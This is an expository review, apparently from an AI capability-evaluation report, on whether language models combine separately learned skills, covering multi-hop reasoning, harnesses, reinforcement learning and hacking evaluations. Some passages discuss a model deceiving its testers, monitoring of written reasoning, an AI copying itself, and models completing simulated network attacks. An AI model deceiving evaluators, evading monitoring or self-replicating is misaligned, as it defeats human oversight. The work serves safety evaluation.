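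Two experiments from 2026 help explain the mixed results. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. For one group, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. In the best condition, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about people in that group. For everyone else it correctly answered 1%, although it still recalled 82% of the single facts about them. The researchers conclude that a model's initial training must include combined statements about people before it can combine facts about them itself.

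That conclusion is too strong for the case where one fact was real, because the fictional people appeared in the Llama model's training data only in single facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports a narrower one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on symbolic facts and on two-hop combinations of some of them. The network learned to answer new combinations even when the first fact had appeared only alone in training, but it failed whenever the second fact had appeared only alone.

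Zhang and colleagues traced this to the different functions that lower and upper layers learn. The lower layers find the intermediate item correctly. For a single fact, they also find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to convert it into output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they have not been trained to do for facts seen only alone. When the researchers passed the signal through the same layers a second time, so that the layers that look up facts were used twice, accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially.

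This would fit the programming-language result, since ordinary text probably mentions the creators of real languages in many combined statements. But Balesni and colleagues don't explain the difference, and nobody has checked this explanation on their models.

Latent two-hop reasoning, in which a model combines two facts without writing out the intermediate step, develops only slowly as ordinary training is scaled up. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks for someone's birth year. Most models that answered the one-step version correctly at least 99% of the time scored near 33%, the rate expected from guessing among the three years. Only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most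 of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

The strongest commercial models now do much better than this. GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that require combining four or five facts, without writing out any intermediate steps. The failures of small models are therefore evidence that knowing the parts does not guarantee being able to combine them, but not that this limit will last.

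### What a harness changes

Two-call composition is a very simple harness, since software outside the model carries the result of one step to the next. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies more elaborate harnesses, in which the model decides how to divide the task.

A common agent harness adds every action and result to the prompt. As the task goes on, the model has to choose its next step based on a longer and less familiar record. The Recursive Language Model harness instead keeps long material outside the prompt. The model writes code that selects pieces and sends each to a fresh language model call containing only that piece. The whole task may be new, but each call receives a kind of problem the model already handles well. The researchers call such inputs *locally in-distribution*.

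The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, scores on the long versions rose along with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. A harness that let the model write code but not make further model calls was enough when a program could solve the whole problem. It did worse when the task required reading and judging many separate passages.

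A harness did not make every skill transferable, as the model still had to learn how to divide each type of problem. The researchers also trained a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the short tasks and tested it on eight harder benchmarks. Its average score in the recursive harness rose by only 2.4 points. Training on artificial tasks built around strategies the researchers expected to work on those benchmarks produced a gain of 12.4 points. They call the resulting model RLM-27B.

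The researchers then arranged 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time into random sequences of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. Multiplying the four success rates gives an expected completion rate of about 90%. The model completed 55.2% of the sequences, even though it could try each task twice. Some of the shortfall may come from choosing tasks the model had already solved, since this makes 97.5% an overestimate of its true success rate, but a true rate of 93% would still give an expected completion rate of 75%.

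RLM-27B usually worked through all four tasks in one growing record. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the completion rate to 47.2%. After further training on making these handovers, its completion rate was 77.5%. The harness had allowed handovers from the start, so the gain came from learning to make them.

### Which system the question is about

Whether a model can combine two skills depends on the system being tested, which could be one call with an immediate answer, a model that writes out its reasoning, or a harness that calls the model many times. The digit skills gave opposite results in one call and in two, even though the model and soft prompts were the same.

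Ruling out a dangerous ability requires considering the most capable system an attacker could assemble. An attacker can pass one answer into a second request with a few lines of code, so a model's failure to combine two skills in a single call is weak evidence that an attacker couldn't combine them. In the two-call experiments, however, people chose the skills and their order, so success shows what a model could do for someone who already has a plan, but not that it could supply the plan to a novice.

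Single-call ability matters more for oversight. If a model has to write out its steps to carry out a harmful task, people or other software can read them and intervene. This motivated the work of Balesni and colleagues, but they warn against being reassured when models fail two-hop questions. The prompt might already contain most of the facts a model needs to plan how to deceive its testers, and combining facts in the prompt is easier than combining two facts recalled separately from training. They suggest having agents attempt complete harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

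## Whether reinforcement learning on separate skills teaches their combination

Pairs of soft prompts that failed in one call did somewhat better after training on eight examples of the combination. Developers train reasoning and coding models on far more examples, largely by *reinforcement learning*. In the form used for mathematics and programming, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the steps in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. This method doesn't require example solutions, but it does require problems whose answers a program can check.

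A developer could use reinforcement learning to strengthen component skills one at a time. Experiments since 2025 seem to disagree about whether a model trained this way also learns to combine them. Differences in the tasks each model was trained on explain much of the disagreement.

### An early theory of combined skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) predicts that language models learn to combine skills as they learn the individual skills. The theory treats training text as passages that each require a random handful of skills to understand. It assumes that a model makes fewer mistakes of understanding as it gets better at predicting text. Under these assumptions, halving the rate of such mistakes makes a model as competent at pairs of skills as it previously was at single ones.

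Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested combinations of skills in *Skill-Mix* later that year. The tester draws *k* skills at random from a list that includes metaphor and spatial reasoning, draws a topic, and asks the model for a short text on it that shows all *k* skills. A grader then checks whether each skill is present.

Drawing the skills at random makes it unlikely that the model has seen the combination before. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs but about 75 million sets of five. If each skill appeared in one passage in a hundred, independently of the others, five particular skills would appear together in one passage in ten billion, so a training set of a billion passages would probably contain no example of them. Skills in real text are not independent, but a random draw mostly produces sets of skills that writers rarely have a reason to combine. GPT-4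 did reasonably well with five skills, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that it could combine skills in ways it had not seen.

The theory and the test both concern models trained on text that mixes skills in almost every passage, so they don't show what happens when a model practises two skills only separately. To find out, researchers have to control what the model practises, which is easiest if they invent the skills.

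### Invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings of characters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can solve problems that use them only if it has learned what each function does. One function deletes vowels and another reverses the string, so applying both in that order turns "planet" into "plnt" and then "tnlp".

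The researchers first taught all 25 functions separately to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model solved single-function problems with the definitions provided. The researchers then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to recall what each function did from its name.

Three copies of the model then went through reinforcement learning. One practised single functions, another practised pairs, and the third practised both. The pairs used only some of the functions, and the tests used combinations of the others.

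The copy that practised single functions reached about 90% on them. The product baseline is therefore 81% for two functions and 73% for three, but the copy scored below 25% on two and close to zero on three. It could write out its reasoning, unlike the models in the one-call tests, so a lack of space for intermediate results cannot explain the failure.

The copies that practised pairs improved even on chains longer than those they had practised. Their accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four, and they solved some problems with five. Their chaining was still far from perfect. The copy that practised only pairs scored 64% on new pairs. If errors are independent, that implies 80% accuracy per function and 51% on three-function problems, but it solved only 27% of those.

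Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the errors on three-function problems. Before practice on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After practice on pairs, no response ignored the combination, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function. Chaining thus behaved like one more skill in the product, alongside the functions. While that skill was missing, the composite test gave little information about how well the model could carry out each function.

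The training method mattered as well as the training problems. For comparison, the researchers used supervised training, repeatedly collecting the model's correct solutions to two-function problems and training it to imitate them. This model solved only 15% of problems with new pairs of functions and never more than 2.6% of those with three functions. Both methods reinforce the model's correct solutions, but reinforcement learning also makes incorrect ones less likely.

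Researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a new ability or merely makes a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally. If the untrained model already has the ability, it should catch up when given enough attempts. It did so on problems with one or two functions, but on five-function problems the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

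The ability to chain functions also carried over to a different task. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of both Countdown and the string functions, and the model solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement learning that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. None of this reinforcement learning involved Countdown. A model that had trained on pairs of string functions but had never learned the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

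### Two studies in which combination failed

A few months earlier, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) had run a similar experiment with mathematics in *OMEGA*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems that each required one of two skills, then tested it on problems that required both. After training, accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%. Accuracy on the combined problems improved little or not at all in most cases, with typical gains of about 6 points.

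This agrees with the results for string functions, where the model that practised only single functions also failed. Sun and colleagues deliberately left combined problems out of the training. Some of the component skills also remained weak. Training raised accuracy on a pattern-matching skill, for instance, only from 6% to 22%, so the model should not be expected to do well on combinations that depend on it.

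The combined problems in *OMEGA* are also a harder kind of problem. One pair of skills is finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factor into $(x^3-1)(x^2+1)$ and $(x^2-4)(x^2+1)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. To find it, the model has to realise that an idea it practised on whole numbers also applies to polynomials, rather than just pass the output of one skill to the other. Training did not improve performance on problems that combine this pair.

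Gains on the combined problems varied by pair, and the two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one practised skill with a neighbouring mathematical skill, the gains shrank considerably, and replacing both often eliminated or reversed them. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a combination if the skills are conceptually close and the model has practised them enough.

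*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) presents the more serious conflict, because its model did practise combined problems. The problems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10, as hours do on a clock, and each number has a scrambled label. In some problems the model carries out a series of operations, and in others it works backwards from a result to an unknown starting number. A combined problem chains several of these, using each answer in the next.

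Krishnamurthy and colleagues used supervised training to prepare two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained both on separate problems of each kind, and one also on worked examples that chained two short problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train both versions on chains of three to five problems. The version already trained on chains of two improved substantially, while the other did not improve. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend an existing ability to combine skills but does not create one, and they describe this as in tension with the string-function results.

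### Why a model needs an occasional success

How reinforcement learning works suggests an explanation. The usual algorithms compare each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, none is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If attempts are independent, even a group of 16 seldom contains a success once the success rate falls to 1%:

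| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Yuan and colleagues used groups of 16 and trained on pairs. Their model already solved about 5% of the harder three-function problems before this training, so it must have had a fair number of successes to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used groups of eight and started with chains of at least three. Their model had never seen even two problems chained together, so it may have succeeded too rarely to learn anything.

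Results from *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this account. When models were trained directly on chains of four string functions by reinforcement learning, accuracy stayed below 3%. Models that first had supervised training on composed examples started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised them to about 50%, with half as much training text as the direct method. On an easier set of functions that leave the string's length unchanged, accuracy was 48% after supervised training and 61% after reinforcement learning, while the direct method again stayed below 3%.

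These results also qualify the poor showing of supervised training on pairs of string functions. That training used examples from the model's own successes, whereas the supervised warm-up here clearly gave models a usable ability to combine skills. Reinforcement learning then seems to make that ability more general. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also supports this view. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model that learned separate skills by supervised training and then practised combined tasks by reinforcement learning scored 37% on a test designed to expose reliance on memorised patterns. A model with supervised training on the combined tasks scored 10%. The two training methods differ in several respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

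Occasional success could plausibly explain the conflict, but this is untested. The experiments also differed in model size and family, the number of practice problems and how the models first learned the separate skills. A direct test would have the unsuccessful model in *Select and Improve* practise on chains of two before chains of three.

### Practice on the whole improves the parts

He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that practice on a combination of skills also teaches the separate skills, even if the reverse often fails. Their tasks involve data structures, which are ways for programs to organize stored information. A component task might be to insert one number at a given position in a list, while the composite task is to perform a series of insertions and deletions and give the final list.

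Reinforcement learning on single operations usually improved performance on those operations but barely improved performance on series of them. Training on series substantially improved performance on series, and usually preserved or improved performance on single operations too. The difference between the two kinds of training was larger when a series mixed insertions with deletions than when it repeated one operation, and largest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model must later combine. On those branching tasks, every model was close to perfect on the single operations, but the performance of the model trained only on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer.

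Part of this advantage may come from more practice. Both groups of models trained for the same number of steps, but each composite problem contains several operations, so the models that practised series carried out more operations per problem. That could explain why they did so well on the parts. It is a less convincing explanation for the failures on branching tasks, since the models trained on single operations had already mastered those operations.

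He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let *ε* be the model's average error rate on the component problems it practises. For each kind of step, take the expected number of times it comes up in a correct run of the composite task and divide by its share of the component practice. Let *C* be the largest of these ratios. Then

$$P(\text{composite task fails}) \le C \times \varepsilon$$

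If a ten-step task contains the same mix of steps as the practice, *C* is 10, and an error rate of 1% guarantees that the model fails at most 10% of tasks. But if one kind of step comes up once in every task and makes up only 0.1% of the practice, *C* is at least 1,000 and the same error rate guarantees nothing. A model that always gets this step wrong could score 99.9% on the component problems, or on an evaluator's component test with the same mix, and fail every composite task. Branching tasks can also require the model to choose between several available steps. Practicing one step at a time never involves this choice, so no component score can provide a guarantee for these tasks.

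If a mistake in the first step of a composite task always ruins the final answer, a good score on the whole task guarantees a good score on that step, at least on the inputs that occur in the composite tasks. For example, a model that fails 5% of composite tasks can make a mistake in the first step at most 5% of the time. The guarantee disappears if the model can notice and repair its mistake, as a harness with retries may allow.

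The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, but some evidence comes from more practical ones. In a pilot study, He and colleagues trained a model to turn users' requests into calls to software tools. Practice on single-call requests transferred poorly to requests that needed several calls, while practice on multi-call requests worked well for both. But composite practice brought only modest improvements on new tasks that required skills the model had not practised, such as handling data in several dimensions.

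Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, tested composite practice on ordinary mathematics problems. They joined two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, if the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1, they call the first answer *X* and replace the 1 with *Y*, defined as *X* − 6. They used reinforcement learning to train some models on the original problems and others on joined pairs, then tested all of them on chains of three problems.

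| Model size (billions of parameters) | Chains of three, after training on single problems | Chains of three, after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models trained on pairs also scored 3 to 11 points higher overall on standard mathematics and science tests. Training on two unrelated problems in the same prompt did not have this effect, and it left the 4-billion-parameter model worse than training on single problems did. The improvement therefore seems to come from the dependence between the problems. Models rarely bypassed this dependence, since only 0.43% of the solutions analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong answer to the first problem.

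However, training on single problems also helped with chains. Xu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version given further reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, which scored 2.3 points higher on single problems and 6.6 points higher on chains. An ordinary mathematics problem usually takes several steps, so a model that solves it has already practised carrying results from one step to the next. A task that an evaluator counts as one skill may therefore require several, which makes it hard to say that a model has practised its skills only separately.

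### Which combinations come first

The number of steps is an incomplete guide to how soon a model will learn a combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, where every solution has a definite structure. Two solutions can use four numbers and three operations but put them together differently:

- In (9 − 3) × (5 − 1) = 24, the work divides evenly between two small calculations.
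- In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, nearly all the work comes after the first division sign.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models learned balanced structures first and most reliably. They struggled most with structures like the second example, especially those that began with a division. The smallest model's answers were right 61% of the time when they divided one number by a calculation with the other three, 77% when the longer calculation came first, and 88% when the two sides were balanced. The largest model's figures were 80%, 83% and 91%.

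Park, Kaur and Arora attribute the difficulty to the need to look ahead. A model writes from left to right, so it has to write "8 divided by" before it has worked out what should follow. When they trained a model on worked solutions instead, it learned the structures in a different order, so the order depends on the training method as well as the task. They also studied a model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. In its supervised training data, 35% of the relevant proofs had most of the work in the second of two parts. After reinforcement learning, this was true of 29% of the model's own proofs on the same problems. The drop is consistent with the Countdown results, but the researchers had no access to the model from before reinforcement learning, so they could compare its later proofs only with the training data.

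The models also generalised beyond the structures they practised. The researchers removed every puzzle with a solution of the form *A* ÷ *B* + *C*, along with all its four-number extensions. A model trained on the rest still learned to use the missing form, and later its extensions. Before reinforcement learning, models could write expressions of this form but lacked the ability to recognise when to use them, and they hardly ever used them for the right puzzles even with 512 times as many attempts as in training.

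None of the models had practised puzzles with five numbers, but they solved 68% to 75% of them within 32 attempts, and 41% to 45% of puzzles with six numbers. The smallest model soon produced most of the possible five-number structures at least once, but took much longer to use them reliably. Before it became reliable, someone who could check answers easily, as in Countdown, could already use the ability by retrying.

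### When training continues after the tests

If an evaluator finds that a model has all the component skills for a dangerous task but cannot combine them, these experiments suggest that further training can quickly change that, provided it includes composite tasks at which the model occasionally succeeds. Short chains are enough to begin with, since practice on pairs improved performance on chains of three and four. Combinations that require a new idea, as in *OMEGA*, or a plan made well in advance, as in the harder Countdown puzzles, are likely to take longer to learn.

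Repeating the component tests after further training might not reveal what a model has gained. Xu and colleagues took a partly trained model and kept only the 7,200 practice problems on which all its attempts were correct. More reinforcement learning on those problems raised its average score on other tests by only 0.4 points, even with up to 32 attempts at each problem. Training on the same problems joined into pairs raised it by 2.7 points. The model already had a perfect score on the original problems, so retesting it on them could not have shown either gain.

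If the transfer from string functions to Countdown is typical, training could help a model combine the skills for a dangerous task without resembling that task. For example, training a model to carry out long programming projects might make it better at combining hacking skills it already has. The evidence so far comes from one small model and two artificial tasks, and the model needed the basic skills of the second task before any transfer occurred. A model that lacks a component skill is therefore more reassuring than one that has the skills but fails to combine them, though further training can also supply missing skills.

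The failures of small models that practised isolated skills are also a poor guide to the strongest commercial models. As Krishnamurthy and colleagues note, developers apply reinforcement learning to mathematics, programming and software engineering, and a software project itself requires combining skills. Such models have therefore practised combining skills extensively before anyone tests them.

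Reinforcement learning works most easily where a computer can check the result and the model can try many times. Capture-the-flag hacking exercises meet both conditions, while a laboratory experiment that takes days meets neither. For abilities that meet both, evaluators should repeat the end-to-end test after each substantial round of training, even if the component scores have not changed. Other people can train a model further once its parameters are published, so a developer who plans to publish them should give a copy of the model some practice on composite tasks before concluding that it cannot combine its skills.

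## Question-answering systems that got the whole right and a part wrong

Most of the models described so far had the component skills but failed to combine them. The reverse has come up only briefly, in the 22 cases where language models in training passed a test of a composite task before they passed a test of one of its components. Researchers had already seen this in question answering, while studying whether systems that answer two-hop questions really take both steps.

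Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...?*, tested three leading systems on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that people wrote about pairs of linked Wikipedia articles. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two that together led to the answer and eight distractions. They used a trained model to split each question into two sub-questions, and simple rules to find the answer to the first. That answer is usually the title of one of the two articles, and the answer to the second is the same as the answer to the full question. Human annotators then corrected the results and discarded questions that did not need both steps.

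One question asks in which year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The first sub-question asks which film that was (*End of Days*), and the second asks in which year the band performed a promo for *End of Days* (1999). A system answered 1999 to both the full question and the second sub-question, but it named the film as *True Lies*, which also stars Schwarzenegger. Tang and colleagues suggest that the system found the date by matching words. A paragraph about one of the band's songs has 1999 close to the band's name, so the system could answer without knowing which film the question meant.

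Under exact scoring, the systems failed at least one sub-question in 50% to 60% of the cases where they answered the full question correctly. Exact scoring was too harsh, since it rejected "1986 to 2013" where the expected answer was "from 1986 to 2013". More lenient scoring lowered the range to between 38% and 49%.

The lenient results also show how well a rule-out inference would have worked:

| System | Full question right, all cases | Full question right when the first sub-question failed | Full question right when the second sub-question failed |
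|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 71% | 65% | 46% |
| DecompRC | 77% | 73% | 42% |
| CogQA | 67% | 60% | 29% |

Failing the first sub-question barely changed a system's odds of answering the full question. An evaluator who took that failure as proof that the system could not answer the full question would have been wrong 60% to 73% of the time. Failing the second sub-question was more informative, but systems that failed it sometimes still answered the full question. This is odd because the second sub-question asks for the same answer and also names the film, so it should be easier. In these cases, the system probably had trouble with the form of the sub-question.

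### Harder problems that contain easier ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, looked for the same pattern in mathematics, programming and following instructions. GPT-4 drafted harder versions of 732 existing problems, and human annotators chose and revised the drafts. Each hard problem had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus more. In one example, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the easy problem is to find the number of bedrooms. The hard problem adds that each bedroom has two windows, and the task is to find the number of windows.

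The nesting matters because people are poor judges of what is easy for a model. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), such as counting tangled loops, people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) warns that computational complexity is also an unreliable guide to difficulty unless one knows what the model was trained on.

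Yang and colleagues measured how often a model solves the easy problem given that it has solved the hard one. If $P(a_i)$ is the model's chance of solving easy problem *i* on one attempt and $P(b_i)$ its chance of solving the hard version, the consistency score is

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, so it failed the easy problem in about 8% of the cases where it solved the hard one. However, random slips also count as inconsistency in this score. A model that has every skill it needs but slips at random on 5% of easy problems would score 95%, however it did on the hard ones. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8%, almost the same as its 96.2% accuracy on the easy problems.

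For some pairs, a missing skill cannot explain why a model fails the easy task after passing the hard one. One easy task is to write a riddle without commas, and the hard version also requires at least six sentences. Any riddle that passes the hard test would also pass the easy one, so a model that succeeds at the hard version has shown the component skill. GPT-4 Turbo still scored only 91.8% on the instruction tasks.

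Another of GPT-4's failures shows how a part can be harder alone than inside the whole. Four painters work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the easy problem is to find how many hours each of them worked. GPT-4 correctly found 9 hours a day for 21 days, or 189 hours, but then divided by four. The hard problem is to find how much of a 70,000-yuan budget remains after paying each painter 80 yuan an hour. This time GPT-4 treated the 189 hours as one painter's work, multiplied by four, and reached the right answer of 9,520 yuan. The number of painters is a distraction in the easy problem because only the hard one requires it.

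### Four explanations

A system may succeed at the whole and fail a part for at least four reasons, and different evidence would support each:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| The system took another route that does not need the part | The whole still succeeds when the system has no means of doing the part | The composite ability came first |
| The system has the part, but the test did not bring it out | The part succeeds with better elicitation | The component test was wrong |
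| The test of the part is harder or noisier than its use in the whole | The result changes with repetition, rewording or scoring, or the part succeeds in the form the whole requires | The component test was wrong |
| The system remembered or guessed the answer to the whole | The whole fails on fresh versions, or succeeds no more often than chance | The composite test was wrong |

When a model answers a whole question correctly but gets a part wrong, it has acquired the composite ability before the supposed component only if it reached the answer by another route, which means the component was never necessary. Otherwise, the model may have the component skill but not show it, the test of that skill may be poor, or the model may have memorized or guessed the answer to the whole question without having the composite ability.

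The last distinction is not always clear in practice. A system that has memorised the steps of one attack cannot plan attacks in general, but it may be able to carry out that one. Whether this is a measurement error depends on whether the evaluator wants to know about attacks of that kind or only about that one.

### Closing off the other routes

*Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) reports an earlier finding that only 27% of HotpotQA's questions required reasoning over more than one paragraph, partly because the distractions were weak. Tang and colleagues' annotators had removed the questions they thought did not need both steps, but they missed the Guns N' Roses question. People can misjudge which steps a task requires even when the task is only one sentence long.

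In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) used the same sub-questions but filtered the questions with models, discarding any that the models could answer with one of the necessary documents missing. This removes most questions that can be answered from a single document or from memory. On the remaining English questions, the open model Gemma-3-27B got at least one sub-question wrong in 12% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly.

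That is far below the 38% to 49% of the older systems, but the results are not directly comparable because Gemma is newer and much larger, and it received only the two necessary documents, without the eight distractions. The filter probably explains part of the drop, but nobody has measured how much.

In most of the remaining failures, the model got the first step wrong, but Meng and colleagues found that it was still using the first document. They removed pieces of the input and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect, and its share was usually larger when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly. Adding distracting documents on similar topics also sharply lowered accuracy on these questions. So the model did not bypass the first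 document, although it could have used a clue there without identifying the person or film that links the two documents.

The pattern was more common when the question and the documents were in different languages. When Chinese questions were paired with documents in another language, 33% of correct answers came with a failure on only the first sub-question, compared with 16% when the documents were also in Chinese. Some of these failures may be scoring errors, since a model that identifies the right actress but writes her name in the wrong script would fail the sub-question. On the full questions, Gemma answered in the wrong language more often when the query was in Chinese, Arabic or Russian.

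A more general way to check whether the whole depends on a part is to give the model the part's answer. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this with 12 models that process images as well as text. They split ten tasks into smaller ones and included right or wrong answers to the smaller tasks in the prompt. In one task, supplying the answer to a single component raised accuracy on the whole from 27% to 65%, eliminating about half the failures.

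The lowest-scoring component was rarely the one that mattered most. On tasks with many components, supplying the answer to the lowest-scoring one gave 36% of the gain from supplying all the answers, while the best choice of a single component gave 76%. A low score on a component therefore doesn't show that it limits performance on the whole task.

Results with wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a model that still succeeds after receiving a wrong answer to a component may nonetheless need that component. Wrong answers improved performance on reasoning tasks in 10 of the 12 models. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a wrong answer can help guide the reasoning, perhaps by showing which steps to take. The model might then redo the step correctly, so its success would not be evidence that it used another route.

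Evaluators could also test the steps in a model's written reasoning. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, extracted sub-questions from the written reasoning of five models instead of relying on human annotators. A model is then less likely to fail a test of a step it never used, although written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

### Finding errors in the tests

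A model can seem much weaker at a component skill when it has to answer without reasoning first. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models on four-step questions and on each step separately. GPT-5.2 answered 71% of the second steps correctly when it had to respond at once and 94% when it could reason in writing. If an evaluator tested components with quick questions but gave the whole task to an agent that reasons at length, some components would seem to be missing only because they were tested without that reasoning. Ordinary prompts hid the image models' ability to draw small blue circles in a similar way.

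Long reasoning can cause a different error. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the four-step questions from 55% to 73%, but lowered its exact-match score from 21% to 15% when the model had to write the answer itself. Gu and colleagues inspected the responses and found that the scoring program often could not extract the answer from the long prose around it.

Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. In examples from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option when asked for $(x+2)^2$ given that $\sqrt{x+2}=2$, but the right one in all seven rewordings. It solved a much harder problem about complex numbers in its original wording, but in only two of seven rewordings. Someone who used only the original wordings would have concluded that the model could do the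 hard problem but not the easy one.

Repeating a test helps to separate unreliable performance from inability. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents on difficult questions. Agents were consistently wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where their behaviour was consistent, and at least one run was correct in 27 of the 69 cases where it varied. So a failure that recurs in the same form is better evidence of a missing skill than one failure among varied attempts, though better elicitation might still show that the agent has the skill.

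Guessing inflates scores on the whole task. GPT-5.4 scored 71% on the four-option multiple-choice version of Gu and colleagues' questions. If it picked at random whenever it could not work out the answer, it solved about 61% of the questions and guessed another 10% correctly. About one in seven of its correct answers would then be a guess, and it would also have failed a step on many of those questions. Asking for a written answer largely removes this problem. An evaluator can detect memorised answers by changing the names and numbers in a problem, since a model that remembers only the original answer will fail the new version.

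Component skills often do matter, however. In Gu and colleagues' tests, written reasoning improved accuracy on the whole question by 22 points when the models could answer all four steps separately, and not at all when they failed three of the four. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, found that when models had to combine facts from 18 documents, their accuracy fell to the level they reached on the fact they were most likely to overlook. Reasoning models largely avoided this by finding the facts wherever they appeared.

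### What a failed component test can rule out

Ruling out a dangerous ability because a model failed a test of one component can be a mistake, either because the ability doesn't require that component or because the test result was wrong. The chance of at least one wrong result grows with the number of components tested. Suppose a model has all five component skills of a dangerous task and answers a question on each correctly 95% of the time. An evaluator who asks one question per component and rules out the task after any wrong answer has a 23% chance of clearing the model by mistake.

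Evaluators can fix this kind of error by allowing three independent attempts at each question and counting any success, which lowers the chance of wrongly clearing a model to below 0.1%. The questions must require written answers, because a model guessing among four options would pass 58% of the time in three attempts. Evaluators should also reword the questions and let the model reason as freely as it would during the whole task.

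None of this helps if the model doesn't need the component. An AI system copying itself, for example, might skip a step that its testers thought essential. Waiting for the component to appear would not give a warning either, because practice on a whole task can improve its parts, so the missing skill may appear only after the dangerous ability. To find out whether a component is necessary, evaluators have to withhold or supply it in an end-to-end test and see how performance on the whole task changes.

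## Hacking skills and complete attacks on simulated networks

Computers can score tests of both single hacking skills and complete attacks, so the two are easier to compare in hacking than in most dangerous fields. A capture-the-flag challenge tests one or a few skills, such as taking a program apart to find its weakness. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a complete attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the same models on both.

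According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

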